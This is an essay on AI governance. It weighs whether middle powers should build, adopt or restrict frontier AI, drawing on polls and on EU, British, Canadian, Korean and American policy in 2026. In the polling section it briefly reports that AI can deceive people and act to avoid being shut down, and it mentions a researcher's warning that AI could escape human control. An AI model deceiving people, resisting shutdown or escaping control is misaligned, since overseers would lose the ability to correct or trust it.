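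Suppose a Canadian laboratory could build an AI system that does AI research without human help, and a less careful foreign company is trying to do the same. Assume the Canadians would finish first if they tried, and that only the first system matters. The Canadian system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company's a 15% chance.

| Situation | Risk if Canada builds | Risk if Canada refuses |
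|---|---|---|
| The company will certainly build its system, and Canada's entry changes nothing else | 10% | 15% |
| The company has only a 60% chance of building its system | 10% | 9% |
| The company will certainly build its system, but competition makes both sides cut corners | 16% | 15% |

If only the risk matters, Canada should build in the first case and refuse in the other two. With the original 10% and 15% risks, refusing is safer whenever the company's chance of building is below two-thirds. Refusing could lower that chance if it helped persuade the company's government to forbid the project. The table leaves out the benefits of a system that works, which would count in favour of building.

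The least realistic assumption is that Canada would finish first. A project that came third would prevent nothing and might still make the leading projects hurry. The argument therefore applies much better to the United States, whose companies might finish before a Chinese rival, than to any middle power.

Governments already use this argument to defend arms sales. In 2014, after police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States. James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, replies that a seller needs evidence beforehand that someone else would supply the same quantity at the same price, since an extra supplier can drive prices down and let a regime buy more. An official who never checks seems to act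 wrongly even if he turns out to be right. If a government builds frontier AI because China otherwise would, it should likewise have evidence that China is trying to, since, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, there is no urgent need to race against someone who is not racing.

Fear of a rival can also cause the race that people fear. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that might one day copy human brains in software, and argues that the front runner has a special duty not to intensify such a race. Among states, the front runner would be the United States. A supporter of competition can reply, following Glover, that "what if everyone did that?" is the wrong test. A country that disarmed alone during a nuclear standoff might not survive, even if the world would be much better if everyone disarmed. But a government that accepts this reply still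 has reason to offer to stop if its rivals do, and to help set up the inspections that would make the offer credible.

People who refuse on principle can appeal to integrity. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) applies Williams's idea to AI developers and argues that it matters whether we build the bad model or someone else does. This argument is harder for a government to make than for George, whose refusal mainly harms himself and his family. A minister's refusal might leave millions of people in greater danger. Williams describes another man, Jim, who can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and he grants that the captives have no interest in Jim's integrity. Integrity is a better reason for Germany to refuse now, when refusing endangers almost nobody, than it would be for a country whose refusal would let someone worse take the lead.

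### Consent to a risk of catastrophe

The 10% risk in the Canadian example would fall on people who never agreed to it, most of them outside Canada. But governments often expose people to danger without each person's consent, as when they let aircraft fly over towns or allow nuclear power stations near borders. If everyone could veto every risk, nobody could drive to work. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes the weaker condition that the risk must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, someone who lives under a flight path can also travel by air, and can claim compensation if an aircraft damages her house.

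Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Even a smaller catastrophe might kill a farmer in Kenya who had gained nothing from the system that caused it. A parliament can accept some risks on behalf of its own citizens if it knows what it is voting on, but not on behalf of people in other countries.

Polls come closest to showing what citizens would accept. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* paraphrases the question as whether developers should pause to reduce the risks, since AI is good enough now, or carry on for "significant benefits". Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain,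 with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between, while 31% to 40% wanted to carry on. In every country, more than half saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity.

That is strong evidence that people are uneasy, but weak evidence of a mandate for a ban, since even British support was within the margin of error of 50%. The pollsters also asked just days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could escape human control. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, thinks people fear AI before they have much experience with it, because a third of respondents had never or hardly ever used AI software, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). But people can have good reason to object to a technology they haven't used, such as a nuclear reactor near their home.

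The same poll found that 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind in exchange for safety. Canada cannot make its voters safe by holding back while developers in California and China continue. The American government could come closer to doing so, but almost half of Donald Trump's voters said the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks.

Other survey questions give different results. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 38% in December 2022, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Yet Stanford HAI reports Ipsos surveys in which the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France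 and 5 in Britain. People who like current chatbots may still not want far more powerful ones. Views in one country also can't be assumed to hold in another. The pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in nine countries and found that attitudes divided more by geography than by ideology, according to Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*.

Support for regulation is broader than support for a pause. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report on a survey conducted in eleven countries in spring 2024, well before the latest scares. In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents wanted the strictest workplace rules when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and were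 much more relaxed when AI also created jobs. This fits Hansson's condition, because people seem willing to accept a risk if others like them stand to gain from it.

Few people know enough to give informed consent. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban, just under half of Americans could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. This ignorance is a reason not to treat their opposition as final, but it is a much stronger reason not to treat their silence as permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73% wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development, while around half expected developers to move quickly with few safeguards.

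Consent is a reason to refuse to build the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe, and to regulate the rest. Supporters of competition can answer that citizens have not agreed to live under Chinese military superiority either, and that patients have not agreed to wait longer for a cure. They are right that no policy leaves people with only the risks they have chosen. But a government that thinks the risk worth taking could still publish its estimate of the danger, ask parliament to set a limit and let foreign governments question the evidence, which would be much easier to defend than taking the risk in secret.

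### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom implies that a Kenyan's lack of a say would matter even if no accident ever happened. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may go years without a beating but still has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination. To end it, the weaker party needs a reliable check on the stronger one, such as a law that a court will enforce.

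People can depend on others without being dominated. German factories depend on Dutch suppliers, but EU law limits the Dutch government's power to stop those suppliers from exporting to Germany. German factories that use Claude have no similar protection against the American government. On Pettit's view, the wrong predates the June 2026 directive, because the American government already had the power to issue it. An ally that softened its complaints about tariffs to protect its access to AI would already have lost some freedom.

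This gives allies a reason to build their own model, keep open-weight copies or seek an access agreement that independent arbitrators can enforce. Critics of Pettit, such as the philosopher Ian Carter, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Canada borders a country that could invade it, yet few Canadians conclude that they need nuclear weapons. A government that buys American AI for economic reasons could likewise treat a cut-off as a risk to manage. That is reasonable for a tax office with a tested substitute, but much less so for an army without one, because the government would always have to avoid offending its supplier, even if the supplier rarely interfered.

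Companies also hold unchecked power over their users. A developer can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change which questions it will answer. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that when large corporations are the only ones promoting their visions of AGI, their power decides whose values win, without legitimacy. Customers have some protection if they can move to a rival or to a public model such as Apertus, which is a good reason to fund public models. But people who aren't customers can't protect themselves by switching, so the danger of domination by companies is a reason to shape AI development as well as to fund public AI.

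A national frontier model would make Canada less dependent on the US government and American AI companies, but it would also give Canada's federal government more power. If the police, army and tax office all ran on one model that the prime minister's office controlled, Canadians might be safe only because the current prime minister was decent. Supporters of a national model can respond by proposing to divide control over it. A court or a parliamentary committee could inspect the model's instructions, and an independent body could approve any change to them. Like the limits Amodei wants in the United States, these checks would have to be in place before the model is.

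For the same reason, non-domination is an awkward principle for supporters of an American lead, which would leave most of the world subject to one government. They can answer that Chinese dominance would be worse, because American courts and elections at least restrain the president at home. But foreigners can't vote in those elections, so the answer is much stronger if the United States accepts enforceable limits on how it may use its lead against them.

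The writer Ramez Naam prefers a world with many models, available to almost everyone, to one supreme system built by the most trustworthy people, because concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He thinks anyone who considers AI an exception has to prove it. One reader replied by asking him to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The objection is a serious one even on Pettit's terms, because a stranger who can release a deadly virus at will also has unchecked power over everyone else. Publishing a model that designs viruses would give people this power over one another, although publishing one that translates documents makes them more independent.

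### Countries with neither models nor votes

Democratic governments may put their own citizens first when they share out benefits, but they have far less right to do so when their choices endanger people abroad. Similarly, a mother may pay her own child's school fees rather than a stranger's, but she may not drive dangerously past the stranger's house to get her child to school on time. This limit matters for countries such as Malawi and Bangladesh, which have no frontier developer, no chokepoint in the AI supply chain to bargain with, and no vote in the countries that have them.

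An example from Glover counts against the argument that a middle power's own contribution to the danger is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits enter a village and each steals one villager's lunch. Troubled by their consciences, they return a week later, when each of the hundred villagers has a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again, and Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. If a frontier project raised the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be about 800,000 of the world's eight billion people.

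Because everyone shares the risk of frontier AI, the countries that build it owe others at least prompt warnings of accidents, a say in how to prevent them, and some of the benefits. The "entente" strategy offers benefits to countries that support the coalition. A government with too few doctors could hardly refuse help from AI, so the offer would secure its political support more than it would fulfill an obligation. Promises to share later are also unreliable. During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries promised to help everyone get vaccines but bought most of the early doses for themselves. A fairer coalition would commit a fixed amount of computing time or model access in advance, without asking for political support.

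Countries that restrict frontier AI also have duties to the people those restrictions may harm. A hospital in Munich has specialists to read its scans, but a rural clinic in Malawi may have none, so a ban that delayed better medical AI could harm the clinic's patients more. Even if Aguirre's reply that survival comes first justifies a ban, it doesn't justify making the poorest countries bear most of the harm.

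The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a partial precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Many of these countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. An AI treaty could avoid some of this resentment by delivering safe medical and farming tools when the restrictions begin.

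Fairness most clearly favours shaping, because common rules can protect people in countries that will never build a model. The Call for Control already asks that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. Democracies could act on this by training evaluators in Kenya and Bangladesh and sending both governments the same accident reports that Britain and Germany receive. Supporters of competition can object that consulting some 190 governments would slow urgent decisions, and that many of those governments are dictatorships that don't represent their people. These are good reasons not to give every government a veto, but they don't justify withholding reports of an accident from countries it could affect.

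## What democratic governments have chosen so far

Most governments combine building, adopting and shaping AI. In a speech covered by ERR News' *Europe needs the ability to build AI power, not just buy it*, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, asked for European models, described a programme to teach AI skills to 100,000 residents by the end of 2027, and invited more countries to sign the Call for Control. These aims are compatible, since a country can train its nurses to use AI and still want someone to test it first. But the combination becomes incoherent when these aims need the same money, or when a government announces one policy and funds another.

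### The European Union's money

The leaders of the 27 EU countries held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) linked Europe's unease to the American directive of June. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent to lead and now needed speed, money and coordination, according to Boursorama (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, spoke to them about the risks. Nobody had expected a major decision, and the leaders agreed only to return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

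The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, described plans at the meeting for seven AI gigafactories, for which she is mobilising about €30 billion. The original plan was a €20 billion fund for four sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, as Infostart's *Brutális pénzeket pumpál MI-fejlesztésbe az unió* (2025) reported in February 2025. The money per site has fallen from €5 billion to about €4.3 billion. If all seven sites still got 100,000 chips each, Europe would have 700,000, shared among many separate users. That is less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks an allied frontier project needs.

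Even this smaller plan has stalled. According to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), the cause is a dispute among member states over how much of the EU's 2028–2034 budget should go to competitiveness. Von der Leyen estimates that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion for chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models (Report.az, *Costa*, 2026). The gigafactories would account for 6% of that amount.

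EU leaders failed to settle the dispute at their budget summit at the end of November, which broke up after more than 12 hours. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, had proposed a budget of €1.78 trillion, down from nearly €2 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*. His compromise would still raise competitiveness funding 120% above the current budget, Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026) reports. If leaders agree on this smaller budget, AI could therefore get much more money than it does now.

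Seven countries want deeper budget cuts, while 17 are defending money for farmers and poorer regions, according to Report.az's *Boycott of negotiations, deep divisions* (2026). Three of the seven, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland, have also joined the European Future AI Initiative, the new research laboratory. Supporting both the cuts and the laboratory is consistent if they want to take the AI money from farm subsidies, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, does put competitiveness and security first. But every member state can veto the budget, so the countries that receive the subsidies would have to agree. The leaders planned to try again on 17 December.

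The Commission has proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy stakes in European companies working on AI, chips and quantum computing. Officials have spoken of €50 billion, but the Commission has not allocated a budget, according to TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund*. UNN's *The EU plans to create a €50 billion fund* (2026) reports that the Commission hopes to attract up to six private euros for each public one. At that ratio, the fund would need about €7 billion of public money and €43 billion from private investors, who have so far been cautious. A report by the investment company Atomico, cited in Mediafax's *Europa versus SUA și China*, found that the United States invested five times as much in AI in the first nine months of 2026 as Europe had in a decade.

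### What the Paris meeting decided

On 2 December the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought European leaders and eight companies to Paris. Macron said Europe could win the AI race. The companies were Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens, and Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes what they promised:

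- Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for advanced models.
- BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots.
- Airbus and Mistral will use AI to help design low-emission aircraft.
- BMW, Mistral and Siemens will build models for designing and testing vehicles.

Only the first of these has much to do with frontier AI. The others apply AI to industries where Europe is already strong, which is closer to what Ding or Leicht would recommend than to a race with OpenAI. That may well be a better use of the money, but it makes Macron's talk of winning misleading.

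The French presidency said the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035. It did not explain how it had calculated this, and the companies' declaration gave no funding figures, according to InfoCom's *Κοινή διακήρυξη οκτώ ευρωπαϊκών εταιρειών για τη βιομηχανική AI* (2026). UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026) reports that Macron said nobody had yet set the timetables or budgets. The most precise target was for a new, industry-funded company to finish its first chip designs by 2028.

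The EU is also paying for a model. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The Commission calls it a "frontier" model. If the developers trained it on as much text as Apertus, about 15 trillion tokens, and used every parameter for each token, training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the threshold Schwab and colleagues set for a frontier developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with that much computation is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

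Some of these policies conflict. France and the Netherlands want the EU to favour European suppliers in strategic technologies, according to IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026). This would give Mistral more customers, but a hospital that had to buy a weaker European model would gain less from adopting AI. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, warned in July that it would be a delusion to think Europe could give up American technology completely, Anadolu Agency reported. Even the European Future AI Initiative has the American chipmaker AMD as a founding partner. A reasonable compromise would be to prefer European suppliers for systems that must keep running during a dispute with Washington, and to let buyers choose the best available model for everything else.

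### Does influence require a frontier model?

Just before the Dublin meeting, Finland and Estonia sent a letter arguing that Europe could still compete at the frontier. According to caleaeuropeana.ro, they called European frontier models an economic priority and the foundation of Europe's influence over the future of AI. If they are right, a government that gives up on building frontier models also loses its influence over how AI develops.

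Several cases count against this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice because they wanted to sell in Europe, which had no frontier developer. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), Costa said after the Dublin summit that experience with the AI Act put the EU in a position to help shape international standards. Britain had influence through the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which found weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed. Finland itself launched the Call for Control with Norway, and neither has a frontier developer.

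But the EU's market and Britain's expertise did not stop the June directive. China, by contrast, has secured regular talks with Washington and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. It has other sources of power, including its army and rare earths, but American officials would have much less to discuss with it if Chinese companies were not close behind American ones.

Having a frontier model therefore probably does give a government influence over how the great powers treat each other, but governments can influence testing and product safety without one. The letter's argument also depends on the model being very good. South Korea produced more notable models in 2025 than any country except the United States and China, and this has given it no obvious say over what OpenAI releases. A European model that was two years behind would be useful if Europe lost access to foreign models, but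 it would give American developers little reason to change their behaviour.

Michal compares dependence on foreign AI with Europe's costly reliance on Russian gas. Europe got through the gas crisis mainly by using less gas and buying more from Norway and the United States, and very little by producing more within the EU. The comparison is therefore a better argument for having several suppliers than for building a European model, although there are far fewer friendly suppliers of AI than of gas.

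### Britain, Canada and South Korea

Britain spends modestly on building. In 2025 it set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies, and up to £2 billion for public computing capacity. It also signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on using their models in public services. It has no law on frontier AI. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

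Britain did not sign the Call for Control at its launch, even though the Call asks for the kind of testing Britain does best. This may be because British testers depend on the goodwill of American companies, and Britain's wider AI plans depend on American investment. The government may also have preferred a text it had helped to write, since the prime minister took part in Macron's Paris meeting on AI safety in November.

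On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to explore working together on computing, military AI and the testing of advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Call, although Norway had launched it only seven weeks earlier. Norway plans to keep pursuing the Call, and will make the safety of frontier models its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain's policy is coherent as long as American companies keep cooperating, but it has no obvious fallback if they stop.

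Canada has been more willing to talk about independence. In his Davos speech in January 2026, Mark Carney told middle powers that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and the companies with the largest data centres.

In 2024 Canada committed C$2 billion to computing capacity and promised its leading developer, Cohere, up to C$240 million. Cohere planned to spend that money on capacity in an Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, warns that hosting a service in Canada does not by itself put it beyond a foreign government's reach. Canada's main AI bill, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems, lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended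 the parliamentary session.

Before Canada and the EU met in Montreal at the end of October, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged them to outline a "Middle Power Charter". Tapscott wanted them to add an AI alliance whose members would share computing centres and research, with common standards that let businesses switch between trusted suppliers. Each member would keep enough capacity at home to manage if the alliance collapsed. Canada's membership of EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, already provides a small part of this and gives Canadian researchers a practical benefit that a charter would not.

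South Korea has gone furthest of the three in building models. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, led by companies such as LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to develop national models, and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages until two remained. The models were meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. The budget was about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million), less than a thousandth of Leicht's estimate for staying at the frontier. Two months later Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips to the government and to companies including Samsung and Hyundai, many of them for use in factories.

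South Korea also has a broad AI law, in force since January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, to manage their risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. South Korea is in Pax Silica and did not sign the Call for Control at its launch. Its policy is the most consistent of the three, because competition between teams, American chips and light regulation all serve its manufacturers. The policy does little to make frontier AI safer, even though American developers' need for Korean memory chips gives South Korea leverage.

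### The United States

Donald Trump said in late September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

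Yet with its June orders to Anthropic and OpenAI, his administration had already restrained AI companies more forcefully than any other democracy had. The government will act against a particular model that alarms it, but doesn't want general rules setting out for companies in advance what it will not allow. This lets the president decide case by case, but leaves everyone else, from a developer in California to a bank in Spain, unable to predict the next order.

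American policy towards China is also mixed. The case for an American lead depends on limiting China's access to chips, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The deal makes sense if AI is mainly an export business, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that a short lead could decide who dominates the world.

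US states have written binding rules where the federal government has not. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. If the challenges fail, California's law could do more to protect Canadians and Germans than anything their own governments have negotiated, because it applies where companies develop the models.

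| Government | Building | Adopting | Restricting | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Seven gigafactories (about €30 billion) and a proposed €50 billion equity fund | About €1 billion to spread AI in industry and public services | AI Act, with some duties postponed | Uses access to its market |
| Britain | Up to £500 million for British AI companies and £2 billion for computing | Agreements with American developers on public services | No frontier AI law; voluntary tests | Offers developers expert testing |
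| Canada | C$2 billion for computing; up to C$240 million for Cohere | Agreement with Cohere on public services | Main AI bill lapsed in 2025 | Signed the Call for Control; joined EuroHPC |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won for national models | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips for government and industry | AI law with very small fines | Belongs to Pax Silica; supplies memory chips |
| United States | Left to companies, four of which planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 | Federal agencies buy AI at steep discounts | State laws; federal orders against particular models | Leads Pax Silica; holds talks with China |

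The building column mixes money already committed with money that officials only hope to attract, and some of it will pay for services other than frontier AI. Even so, the public money in the first four rows combined would not cover one year of Leicht's project.

### Who makes these decisions

Presidents and prime ministers have made most of the important choices so far. Neither the June directive nor the White House accord needed a vote in Congress. Acting without a legislative vote lets governments respond within days of a new danger, but it also lets the next leader drop a policy just as quickly.

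Parliaments matter most when a policy needs a law or a lot of money. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Without that vote, New York might have had no AI law to bring into force. The European Parliament must approve the EU's long-term budget after the member states agree on it. Most of Europe's new public money for AI therefore depends on negotiations in which few participants care as much about AI as about farms and poorer regions.

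Companies often help to write the agenda, even though they have no vote. The eight companies at the Paris meeting began coordinating in February 2025 and have jointly asked for simpler European AI rules. In Dublin, Mensch urged leaders to invest more, and afterwards Macron called on Europe to give its AI companies "their first big contracts", from which Mistral would be an obvious beneficiary. Governments need to hear from people who know how to build models, but Mensch had a product to sell, and neither he nor Hinton spoke for the hospitals and small firms that would have to use it. Inviting a few of those customers in February would be an easy improvement.

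Voters have had the least direct influence. In September's six-country poll, about half of respondents in Britain, Canada and the United States wanted developers to pause, but none of the three governments has adopted that policy. Elections are usually decided by other issues, so a voter who wants a pause may have no major party to vote for. Elections still affect the timing of policy. Macron has said he could not conclude the EU budget after 31 December because of France's presidential election in 2027. If the talks run past that date, French voters will help decide whether Europe builds its gigafactories, probably without hearing much about them during the campaign.
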